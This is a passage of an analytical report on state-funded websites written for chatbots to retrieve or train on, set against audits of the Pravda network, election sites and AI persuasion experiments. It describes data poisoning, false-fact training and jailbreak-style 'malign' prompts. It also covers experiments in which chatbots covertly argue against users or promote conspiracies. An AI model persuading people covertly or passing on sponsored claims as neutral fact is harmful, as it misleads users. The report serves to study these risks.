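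No one has settled whether the number of documents or their share of the training data matters more when other text contradicts the message. The backdoor result favours number, but it comes from a case with no competing text. On a disputed subject, the balance of text on that subject seems more likely to matter, so the sites would have the least influence on the main questions about the war and the most on obscure ones. Parscale's network has published on both. One article casts doubt on the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl whom the Israeli military killed in 2024, according to Correio do Brasil. News organisations around the world covered her death, so a model has plenty of other accounts to learn from. The network also covers joint US-Israeli technology funds, which few independent writers discuss in detail.

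A model's existing knowledge also limits the effect of new text. Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, further trained finished models on large sets of documents that presented false facts as true. The models often treated these false facts much like real knowledge, applying them to related questions and defending them when challenged. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world held up less well. Many of Hanover's claims are accurate but selective, which probably makes them easier for a model to absorb than outright falsehoods and also limits the damage they can do.

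These experiments are limited as evidence about the campaign because the researchers put their text directly into the training data, in amounts they chose, while a website's text has to get past the crawler and the filters first. A small amount of text has the most effect in tuning, but developers select the tuning data themselves, so a publisher can influence it only if the developers happen to choose its pages. Li and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which a little ideologically biased tuning data shifted a model's positions even on topics the data didn't cover.

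### What would count as proof

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic could provide the simplest proof by searching their training data for the eleven Parscale addresses and the Hanover address and reporting how many pages passed the filters. That would settle whether the sites entered training, but not whether they affected the models.

Outsiders would have to compare models without web access. They could test one version whose training data ends before October 2025, when Parscale's firm began publishing, and a later version whose data ends well after Common Crawl first saved the sites. They would ask both versions the same questions many times, and should do so through the developer's API, where they can be sure that search is off.

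For the comparison to be informative, the questions must test claims that began on the sites and spread nowhere else. If the newer model only sounds more favourable to Israel, the cause could be different tuning or a changed news agenda. Hanover's finding about explainer videos is useful for tracing live search, but it no longer suits this test because Responsible Statecraft and others have reported it, and a future model could learn it from them. Less widely reported figures from the same pages would be better.

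A control group would make the result much stronger. For example, the tester could pick 40 such claims from pages that Common Crawl saved and 40 from similar pages that it missed. If the newer model reproduces 12 claims from the first group and one from the second, while the older model reproduces none from either, training on the archived pages is by far the most likely explanation. If the newer model reproduces none of the 80, the pages were probably filtered out or made up too little of the training data for the model to retain the claims, although the test could still miss a faint effect on tone. DFRLab's method of giving a model the first sentence of an article would also be useful once a developer releases a large base model with training data from 2026.

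A model might memorise Hanover's statistics and still answer questions about the war as it did before. To measure a change in slant, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same text, adding the sites' pages for only one of them, and then compare blind ratings of their answers. Only a few laboratories can afford to do this with a leading model, but many could do it with a small one. They could also increase the number of pages in steps from 294 until the answers changed.

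## What audits of similar campaigns found

Researchers have tested chatbots much more thoroughly for Russian propaganda than for Israel's material. Most of that work concerns the Pravda network, the pro-Kremlin websites that DFRLab searched for in Common Crawl. The network copies and translates almost all its articles from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators. In 2024 it published about 3.6 million articles across some 150 sites. The sites have few readers, with one English-language site averaging 955 visitors a month, which is partly why researchers suspect that the network publishes for machines.

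Three audits have measured how often chatbots repeat Russian claims, and their headline figures are 34%, 5% and 70%.

### Three audits of Russian claims

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), which found that 151 of 450 chatbot answers repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network. Another 217 answers debunked the claims, and 82 did neither. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 claims, including one that Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a "malign" prompt written to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

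In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in a Harvard journal, Alyukov, Makhortykh, Voronovici and colleagues (2025) tested whether that result would hold up. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, five closely followed very specific Pravda stories, and three concerned broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers linked to a Pravda site, but only four of those used the link to support the claim.

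In October 2026 GDI tested two language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. It asked only about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites were promoting and mainstream outlets had barely covered.

| Audit | Questions | Answers | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims in neutral, leading and malign wording | 450 from ten chatbots | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | 34% |
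| Alyukov and colleagues | 13, a mixture of broad and very specific | 416 from four chatbots | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| GDI | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | 128 from each of two models | Repeating the claim, even if attributed or disputed | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |

### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the gap comes from how the audits scored answers. GDI asked Claude whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Defence Ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Under GDI's definition, that answer repeats the claim. Alyukov and colleagues would presumably not have counted it, because the answer doesn't confirm the claim.

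GDI also reports how many of the repeated claims each model presented as true, which allows a fairer comparison:

Claude: 70% × 28% ≈ 20% of answers

Mistral: 71% × 48% ≈ 34% of answers

The gap therefore narrows from 5% versus 70% to 5% versus 20–34%. NewsGuard's figure can't be adjusted in the same way because NewsGuard did not report how many of its 151 answers included a caveat.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the remaining differences between audits. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, provides the clearest evidence on wording. Maristany de las Casas asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about five topics related to the war in Ukraine, in five languages, using neutral, biased and hostile versions of each question. On recruitment, for example, the neutral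 version asked whether Ukraine was having trouble finding soldiers, while the hostile one was written as if by a journalist who wanted examples of Ukraine grabbing men off the street. The chatbots cited sources tied to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% to biased ones and 24% to hostile ones.

Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were leading or malign, and NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each wording, so its 34% figure is a poor estimate of what somebody asking an ordinary question would see. Alyukov and colleagues make this objection and add that NewsGuard did not release its full list of prompts or its coding rules.

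There is good reason for NewsGuard's approach, however, because somebody who has heard a rumour may well ask a question that assumes it is true. When asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise. A company that wants to know how its chatbot can fail should test such questions, and hostile ones too, but the failure rate in a stress test should not be treated as the rate in everyday use.

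The 5% figure also depends on the mix of questions. The three broad questions produced 96 answers, none with a Pravda link. But if repeating a question adds no information, those answers count as only three observations, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 63%. The choice of chatbots also matters. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, and the team did not test Perplexity or Mistral.

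*Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) provides better support for the low estimate. Greene and Shapiro built a program that samples documented Kremlin propaganda and news items, writes questions from them and audits the answers, so no researcher picks the questions by hand. Across five models, they found much less propaganda than the small audits suggest, and it was especially rare when the questions resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine.

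Models also differ in how well they resist propaganda. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes an Estonian test of 60 models with 75 questions, in which Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest and Mistral's ranked in the bottom third. GDI also found that Claude flagged or contradicted 60% of the claims it repeated, compared with only 20% for Mistral. But a Claude model scored the answers in the Estonian test, which may have favoured Anthropic's models, even though disinformation experts checked the scoring.

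### Grooming or data voids

The audits also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard presents its results as evidence of LLM grooming, and quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Alyukov and colleagues instead attribute the links to data voids. All 34 answers that linked to Pravda were to narrow questions, 14 from NewsGuard's set and 20 from their own. They argue that if the grooming had worked, the links should have appeared across all kinds of question.

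This is a good argument against the idea that Pravda has changed how chatbots treat the war in general, but a weaker one against an effect through training, because a claim learned in training would appear without a link. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, 17 did not use a Pravda link to support it. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 answers linked to the network's false stories, so at least 95 of the 151 repeated claims came without such a link, in some cases because two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. The claims could have come from training, from other sites that carried the same stories, or from the wording of the question. ISD's Joseph Bodnar said at an event recorded in FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026) that researchers lack the data to tell whether anyone has groomed a model.

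Grooming and data voids can also combine to produce chatbot errors. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, attributes some errors to false stories that end up in search results and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids without targeting them. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whereas a campaign meant to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics. That is a reasonable inference about intent, but someone who asks about Volnoye can get a false answer whether or not the network meant to exploit a data void.

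In Israel's case, the Hanover site and IsraelFact.com answer specific questions, some of them very narrow, so they look more like a deliberate attempt to fill gaps than Pravda does.

Alyukov and colleagues also warn that Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. Dougan's boast is therefore poor evidence that grooming works. The same caution applies to the statement by Parscale's team that popular chatbots were already using its material.

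Data voids don't explain every case. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, asked Claude for the latest casualty figures in the Ukraine war, and Claude cited Pravda even though news organisations cover the subject constantly. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports that a Google search for the same question returned no Pravda page in the first 100 results. Claude uses the search engine Brave, which may have ranked pages differently from Google.

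Another explanation, from FDD, is that a chatbot needs an article's text, while Google can rank the article highly even if the newspaper won't let machines read it. FDD cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream that found 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages. A chatbot can therefore have something close to a data void on a topic that newspapers have covered well.

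Pravda content was still reaching chatbots in 2026. In a later test, NewsGuard asked Claude a neutral question about a false report that China had announced oil deals in yuan with Gulf countries that April. Claude repeated the claim and cited the Iranian state-controlled Tehran Times and a Pravda site.

### The Ballot Brief and political candidates

A small site can be cited far more often when it has little competition. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) reports citation rates for the Ballot Brief, a site that profiles thousands of candidates, of 22% for ChatGPT and 75% for Copilot. To measure these rates, the Washington Post and the data firm Promptwatch asked chatbots from six companies for a voter guide listing every race, and the candidates' views, for one address in each of the country's 3,100 counties. Ben Torres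 Ezrick, a former executive at Google, Zoom and the video platform Rumble, built the site and used AI agents to compile its profiles from the web.

Because they are based on so many answers, the percentages are much more reliable than anything journalists have measured for the Israeli-funded sites. But they apply to one question asked with different addresses, not to election questions in general. Few sites list every race at a given address, so the question also leads almost directly to a data void. Ballotpedia, an established alternative with a staff of about 90, had been blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings. The chatbots also regularly cited two other small sites that rely on AI, DecodeTheVote and Smarter.Vote.

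After the Post showed its results to OpenAI, ChatGPT's citation rate fell to 4% in a second round of tests. OpenAI says it acts when people report problems, so it may have demoted the site. But Ballotpedia also lifted its block that week, so ChatGPT may instead have gained a better source. Claude's rate rose between the two rounds. A measured citation rate can therefore be out of date within weeks.

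Ezrick, who owns the site, says Microsoft's AI products drew on it over 680,000 times in about a month. The count is his own, but it suggests that Copilot uses the site in ordinary conversations as well as in answers to the Post's question. If Clock Tower X receives the same kind of data, it already knows how often Copilot uses Allyvia.

Errors on such sites can reach voters through chatbots. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) found that the chatbots frequently gave incorrect information, often because they cited error-filled websites that also seemed partly AI-made.

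Candidates have started to use GEO too. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes a presentation that the Texas firm Visigent prepared for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to the governor of Massachusetts. Visigent proposed publishing hundreds of policy pages for chatbots, buying placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and posting on Reddit and YouTube. It also proposed tracking how the major chatbots answered political questions and changing the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform.

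Reuters does not show that Minogue accepted the proposal or that the method works. Visigent says six political campaigns are among its clients but won't name them. Fees for this kind of work range from hundreds of dollars a month for monitoring to tens of thousands when it includes consulting and advertising.

In Israel's campaign, by contrast, Clock Tower X and Piro built new websites, which must compete with established ones for search rankings. A paid article on a site that chatbots already use would avoid much of that competition. It might also lack the label that FARA requires on the contractors' own pages if the site's owner didn't know who had paid for it. No public evidence shows that the Israeli contractors have bought such placements, although Piro advertises that it maps the Reddit threads and publishers' pages that models read.

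### What chatbots already cite on Gaza

An Israeli-funded page about Gaza competes with the sources that chatbots already use. Two organisations that regard Al Jazeera, the Qatari-funded broadcaster, as a propaganda outlet have tried to show that it is one of the most important of these sources.

The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *'Reliable' Al Jazeera Is Top Source for OpenAI and Google-Powered AI News* bases the claim in its title on the chatbots' own answers. ChatGPT answered that it had used Al Jazeera and Reuters "very frequently" over the past month. But ChatGPT doesn't tally its citations across conversations, so the ranking is a plausible-sounding answer and not a measurement. The same is true of Gemini's statement that it avoids pro-Israel organisations because they do advocacy and not journalism. The Free Beacon also suggests that reliance on outlets like Al Jazeera may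 explain chatbots' answers about genocide, but it did not test this.

FDD's evidence is much better because its researchers counted links. Between 1 October and 12 November 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, starting a new chat each time and ending every question with "Cite your sources." The questions came in a neutral version and in versions that favoured each side. FDD reports that the chatbots cited Al Jazeera 70% of the time for neutral questions about Gaza, such as "What is the humanitarian situation in Gaza?", and still 65% of the time for questions that favoured Israel.

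The 70% probably does not mean that Al Jazeera appears in 70% of answers. FDD's published list contains 171 questions, which would produce 513 answers from three chatbots. It reports that chatbots cited Al Jazeera for 52% of all questions and counts 228 citations in total, but 52% of 513 answers would be 267. The numbers fit together if a question counts as soon as any one of the three chatbots cites Al Jazeera. In that case, a rate of 70% per question could correspond to only about 33% per answer:

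1 − (1 − 0.33)³ ≈ 0.70

This estimate is rough because it assumes that the chatbots are equally likely to cite Al Jazeera and do so independently of one another. Even a third of answers is a large share for one outlet.

FDD's results also differed greatly by method of access. When it sent its questions through the API, the interface for software developers, the figure for Al Jazeera on Gaza fell from 70% to 45%, and citations of Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency on neutral Gaza questions fell from 14 to two. An automated audit may therefore misrepresent what people see in the ordinary apps.

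FDD's broader finding, that state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57% of answers, depends on FDD's own list of outlets. The list includes Chinese embassies, the Russian Foreign Ministry and media from US partners such as Saudi Arabia and Egypt, but no Israeli outlet or ministry, so a link to Israel's army or to Allyvia would not have counted. FDD has published its data, so other researchers could recount the links with a different list. They could also use the data as a baseline for the campaign, because FDD finished collecting answers within weeks of the Parscale sites' first articles.

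Al Jazeera has more than a million free articles, two decades of archives and no block on the main search crawlers. This is a simpler explanation for its success with chatbots than GEO, which FDD credits. Chatbots would draw on its articles even without GEO. The Hanover site has only 124 reports, so it cannot reproduce that advantage.

A chatbot can cite an outlet without adopting its view. When FDD asked which parts of Gaza Israel controlled, ChatGPT answered "more than 50%" and linked to an Al Jazeera article whose headline said Israel had turned 70% into no-go zones. FDD treats this as a serious discrepancy, but military control and no-go zones are different things. ChatGPT used the source without repeating its most striking figure, and it could do the same with Hanover's reports.

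### Broad and narrow questions about Israel

Gaza is a poor subject for a campaign that relies on data voids. Although many newspapers block chatbots, Al Jazeera, Wikipedia, UN agencies and human rights groups publish a great deal about the war that anyone can read. If the data-void explanation is right, the Israeli-funded sites should rarely appear in answers to broad questions about the war, but more often when a question is narrow or closely matches one of their headlines.

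The journalists' tests mostly fit the pattern that narrow questions produce citations more often than broad ones. Questions about technological cooperation and the "most moral army" produced citations, while Axios's search on the broader subject of Israel and Hamas did not. Politico's result fits less well, since neutral questions about Gaza and antisemitism still brought up the Hanover site.

This agreement is weaker than it looks, because a question can easily be called narrow after it has produced a citation. US military aid to Israel, for example, is a well-known subject, yet Allyvia was Perplexity's top source on whether closer military cooperation would be beneficial. A proper test would count the independent pages that a search returns for each question before asking the chatbots.

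An audit of the Israeli-funded sites could easily repeat the dispute over Pravda. Suppose people ask chatbots 1,000 questions about Israel, 950 broad and 50 narrow, and the chatbots cite the sites in 1% of answers to the broad questions and 40% of answers to the narrow ones. The sites would then be cited in about 30 answers, or 3% of the total, and about two-thirds of those would be answers to narrow questions. A critic who tested only Hanover's headlines could accurately report 40%, while a sceptic who tested only broad questions could accurately report 1%.

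Copilot deserves particular attention in such an audit because it linked to or drew on three different kinds of publisher over a year and a half. Nearly all the Pravda links that Alyukov and colleagues found came from Copilot, the Ballot Brief appeared in three-quarters of its voter guides, and it cited Parscale sites in Drop Site's test. This suggests that Copilot, or the Bing index behind it, is unusually likely to use little-known sites. ISD, which did not test Copilot, found only two Pravda links in 300 answers.

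A campaign can also benefit from answers that do not endorse its claims. Alyukov and colleagues found that a third of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without supporting a false claim presented its sites as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. Such answers are at best a partial success for a site meant to convince users that Ukraine runs bioweapons laboratories. But the Hanover site often argues that no court has reached a verdict and that the figures come from interested parties, so an answer that describes the matter as disputed may be exactly what its sponsors want.

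Blocking the sites would reduce citations of them more reliably than it would keep their arguments out of chatbot answers. When GDI barred Claude from 191 Russian-linked sites, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the Russian claim barely changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Other websites carry the same Russian claims, as NewsGuard had warned. Israel's arguments are even more widely available, on government websites and in newspapers and think-tank reports, so a chatbot that could not retrieve Hanover's pages would still find most of those arguments elsewhere.

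## Whether slanted chatbot answers change opinion

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla et al., 2025) draws on political science to explain that a person must receive a message and then accept it to be persuaded. Citation tests measure part of the first step, but they can't measure whether people accept what a chatbot tells them.

Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute told The Guardian that Parscale was succeeding in influencing chatbots, "but they're not changing the polls, which is what Israel actually cares about". The polls are bad for Israel, but they are weak evidence of the campaign's effect.

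### Polls during the campaign

In February 2026 Gallup found that Americans no longer sympathised more with Israelis than with Palestinians. *Israelis No Longer Ahead in Americans' Middle East Sympathies* (Vigers, 2026) attributed most of the change to independents. Latin Times reported that 60% of the 3,507 adults Pew Research Center surveyed in late March had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53% a year earlier and 42% in 2022. In a July AP-NORC poll, about a third of adults believed Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, two in ten believed it had not, and about half didn't know enough to say, according to *US support for Israel slips as Democrats grow more critical* (Peoples and Sanders, 2026).

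Later polls were no better for Israel. In October the Chicago Council on Global Affairs reported an average rating of 44 on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), down from 58 in 2022 and the lowest since its polling began in 1978. In December a Reagan Institute poll of 2,508 adults found that 58% considered Israel an ally, down from 66% the year before, according to Xinhua's *New poll finds half of young Americans view Israel as enemy* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Half of young Americans see Israel as an enemy* noted that, for the first time in that series, more people opposed sending Israel weapons than supported it. Results depend on the wording of the question, however. In May, 52% of adults still had a favourable view of the Israeli people, even though most disliked Israel's government, according to JTA's *Americans’ views of Israelis have grown more negative, survey finds* (2026).

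The polls cannot show whether the campaign helped Israel, had no effect or backfired, because nobody knows how far support would have fallen without it. In Pew's surveys, unfavourable views of Israel rose by 11 points between 2022 and 2025, or nearly four points a year. Continuing that trend would give about 57% for spring 2026, three points below the actual 60%. But the US and Israel attacked Iran a month before Pew's 2026 survey, and Smeltz and El Baz (2026), in *American Favorability of Israel Drops to Record Low*, link the decline in support to that war as well as to Gaza. The campaign lowered the unfavourable figure by two points if the Iran war would otherwise have pushed it to 62%, but it may have backfired if the war made no difference.

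National polls are also a poor match for the campaign's timing and targets. The Hanover site published its reports in August, after the Gallup, Pew and AP-NORC polls. Clock Tower X mainly targeted young people, especially conservatives, but the steepest fall by party was among Democrats, whose average rating in the Chicago Council's polls dropped from 52 in 2022 to 30. Nobody has published a useful test, which would compare people who saw the material with similar people who did not.

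### What Israeli officials told the press

In July 2026 Israeli officials told Ynet that the money had not helped. One said the government had "paid a lot of money, but the situation only got worse", according to The Guardian. Another asked the public broadcaster Kan what Parscale had done with his fee. Eichner (2026) reported in *Inside Israel’s costly US influence operation* that the efforts may even have deepened tensions with Washington.

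These complaints cover far more than chatbots. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, allocated 545 million shekels to public diplomacy abroad when he took office and another 2 billion (about $670 million) for 2026 and 2027. Control of the budget had passed to the ministry's director general and an outside adviser, so some of the anonymous critics may have had their own reasons to call the spending a failure. They could also have seen private results from the contractors, but they cite none in their published remarks. Their verdict seems to be based on the publicly visible decline in Israel's standing.

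### Two experiments with very different results

Experiments avoid the problem of the missing comparison because researchers decide at random who receives the message.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

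Covert arguments may still persuade people who encounter them, despite the small effect. The chatbot could make its arguments only when the topic came up, and the average presumably includes participants who seldom mentioned it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI systems and humans persuade people who do sit through the argument. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. In the first experiment, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Elite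 debaters, who had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours, moved people by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, an AI model was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

The volume of claims seems to explain most of the AI systems' advantage. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Hanover's reports are similarly dense with figures, but a chatbot that retrieves one may use only a passage or two.

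When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were paid volunteers discussing British policy, and people may hold firmer views about a war they have followed for three years.

### Which is closer to a chatbot citing a sponsored page

Suppose a user asks whether enough food is reaching Gaza, and one of the five passages behind the answer comes from the Hanover site. The covert experiment is the closer match to this case because the user wants information and does not know that anyone is trying to persuade them. But the experiment was a stronger treatment than the campaign can deliver, because the researchers controlled the chatbot and had it argue against the user each time the subject came up. The Hanover site can only supply some of the facts, alongside sources that may contradict them,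 to a model that has not been told to take Israel's side.

In an experiment in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), conversations in which the model only gave information had no detectable effect on people's views. The result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to look for. People did move towards the model's side when the researchers told it to argue for that side. This suggests a mild slant in an informative answer does little, although the slant in those conversations came from the model itself and not from a sponsor's choice of figures.

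The effect of a single persuasive message is a rough upper limit for the effect of one ordinary chatbot answer, which isn't written to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than one written message, which implies that the message moved people by about 7 points. About 40% of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

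Disclosure could reduce the effect further, depending on how explicit it is. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a simple label made little difference, but that the chatbot was less persuasive when people were told it was meant to persuade them and were shown its instructions. ChatGPT's warning about who funds the Hanover Institute is therefore likely to protect users better than a link alone. However, the experiment tested disclosure of the chatbot's own purpose, so a warning about one source among several may work differently.

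Some sceptics argue that attention matters more than persuasive skill. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, gives an example from the US midterms, in which only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign replied to its AI text messages. This is a good reason not to expect much from Clock Tower X's texting, but it applies less to the websites, because a person who asks a chatbot about Gaza is already paying attention. However, the websites reach only people who ask, and only when the chatbot picks their pages.

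### What the experiments leave out

The covert chatbot argued against views that participants already held, but many Americans have no firm view to change. About half of those in the AP-NORC poll could not say whether Israel had committed genocide. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied people more like this group in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, though a later correction reversed the increase. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories. That safeguard would help less against Hanover's reports, which often mislead by selecting facts rather than by stating falsehoods.

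The two main experiments also did not test repeated factual claims. Israeli spending could put the same figure in front of a person in a chatbot's answer, an influencer's post and a text message. That person might come to accept the figure, or the point that no court has reached a verdict, without changing their overall opinion of Israel, and a question about that opinion would miss the change.

The average effect on the public also does not reflect who is using the chatbot. If a journalist copies a misleading aid figure from a chatbot into an article, thousands of people may read it without using a chatbot. An official who puts the figure in a briefing could affect a decision even if public opinion stays the same.

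### A rough estimate

The average effect on US adults over a year is approximately:

share who ask about the conflict × questions each × share of answers slanted × shift per slanted answer

| Input | Middle case | High case | Known or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who ask a chatbot about the conflict | 10% | 40% | Assumed, but about 40% are known to search for information with chatbots, which is a rough ceiling |
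| Questions each person asks | 5 | 10 | Assumed |
| Answers that the sites slant | 3% | 10% | Assumed, since the published tests give examples and not rates |
| Shift per slanted answer, on a scale from 0 to 100 | 1 point | 7 points | Assumed; the high figure comes from the persuasive message |

Middle case: 0.10 × 5 × 0.03 × 1 = 0.015 points

High case: 0.40 × 10 × 0.10 × 7 = 2.8 points

The United States has about 270 million adults, so the middle case means about 4 million slanted answers a year. The campaign could reach millions of people without a detectable change in the polls, because the average shift is so small that a poll with a two-point margin of error would miss an effect a hundred times larger.

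The high case is very generous because it adds up every shift in full, with no fading. If only 40% of the effect lasted, the result would be about 1.1 points, which would still be hard to detect in a single poll.

The covert experiment offers a separate check. Its chatbot argued whenever the topic arose and moved opinion by about 1 point. If the Israeli-funded sites slant 3% of relevant answers and the effect shrinks in proportion, chatbot users would move by about 0.03 points. If 40% of adults use chatbots, the average shift across all adults would be about 0.01 points. This assumes that people bring up Israel as often as the participants brought up economic policy. The two scales also differ, so only the order of magnitude is comparable.

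The shift in opinion per answer accounts for more of the gap between the two cases than any other input. Researchers could measure it fairly cheaply by showing people real chatbot answers about Gaza, with and without a passage from the Hanover site, and asking for their views immediately and again a month later.

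## How developers, the campaign's defenders and critics responded

The companies that run the chatbots could limit the campaign's influence more easily than anybody else, because they decide which pages a chatbot retrieves and what it tells users about them. They have said almost nothing publicly about the campaign.

In October 2025, a month after Clock Tower X registered as Israel's agent, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked six companies for comment, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Only TikTok replied. The Centre asked how the companies stop AI tools from manipulating content, so even full answers might not have covered Parscale's attempt to influence chatbots through websites written for them.

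In March 2026, Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it regularly reviews cases in which Claude presents low-quality sources and works to make them less likely. Google declined to comment, and OpenAI did not reply. Anthropic's statement is the only one known from a developer, and an Axios report the following month quoted none.

| Company | Before the Axios report of 25 April 2026 | After it |
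|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Did not answer the Resource Centre or the Examiner | No known statement on the campaign; published reports on other influence operations |
| Anthropic | Told the Examiner that it reviews low-quality sources | No known statement |
| Google | Alphabet did not answer the Resource Centre; Google declined to comment to the Examiner | No known statement |
| Microsoft | No known statement | No known statement |
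| Perplexity | No known statement | No known statement |

The lack of a recorded response from Microsoft and Perplexity matters most, because Copilot and Perplexity cited Parscale sites in Drop Site's tests without mentioning the Israeli link. It is unclear whether anyone asked either company to explain. Developers often don't respond in such cases. When research found that ten leading models repeated Russian disinformation a third of the time, none of the ten developers responded, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Perplexity did not respond*.

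Any of the five companies could have demoted the Hanover site without announcing it. Microsoft did intervene in Bing, stopping it from summarising the questions that NPR had reported. From outside, a demotion is hard to distinguish from a run of tests in which the site happened not to appear.

Anthropic's statement describes a process that starts after something has gone wrong, and it does not define "low-quality". The missing definition matters particularly for the Hanover reports, which have citations, precise figures and careful caveats. A quality rule would catch spam but could pass a well-made page that a government paid for, so sponsorship needs a separate check.

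### OpenAI's reports on influence operations

In an earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI and Meta removed fake accounts tied to an influence operation by STOIC, an Israeli firm. According to Michigan Public (2024), STOIC had used OpenAI's tools to write articles and comments that the accounts then spread.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) came out on 25 August, the day before The Guardian's investigation of the Hanover site. It describes a similar-looking organisation, the "International Burke Institute", which claimed to be an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI traced its promoters to Russia and banned their ChatGPT accounts. It checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name.

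OpenAI defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". The Burke Institute clearly fits this definition. The Hanover site falls at least partly outside it because the footer names the site's Israeli sponsor, although the think-tank format obscures the sponsorship.

The two cases also differ in how OpenAI could find them. Its investigators started from ChatGPT accounts used to write social media posts for the institute. A publisher who never uses ChatGPT has no such accounts to trace, even if ChatGPT cites its pages every day. OpenAI could still check whether its tools produced Hanover's 124 reports, which AI probably wrote. It did the same check in the Burke case and established that the website's articles had not come from its models.

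OpenAI used the Brookings Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads across platforms and to real audiences, to rate the Burke Institute's impact. The scale is a poor measure for websites aimed at chatbots, because a site with a few hundred visitors a month would score very low even if a chatbot passed its claims on to millions of people.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one. Its section headings cover fake documents, planted articles and mass commenting, but not publishing pages for chatbots to retrieve. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, a summary by Antoniuk (2026), does not mention that tactic either. The Iranian operation may still have reached chatbots. It used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles,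 or have them republished, in about a dozen outlets, and those articles carry no funding label for a chatbot to pass on.

### The campaign's defence

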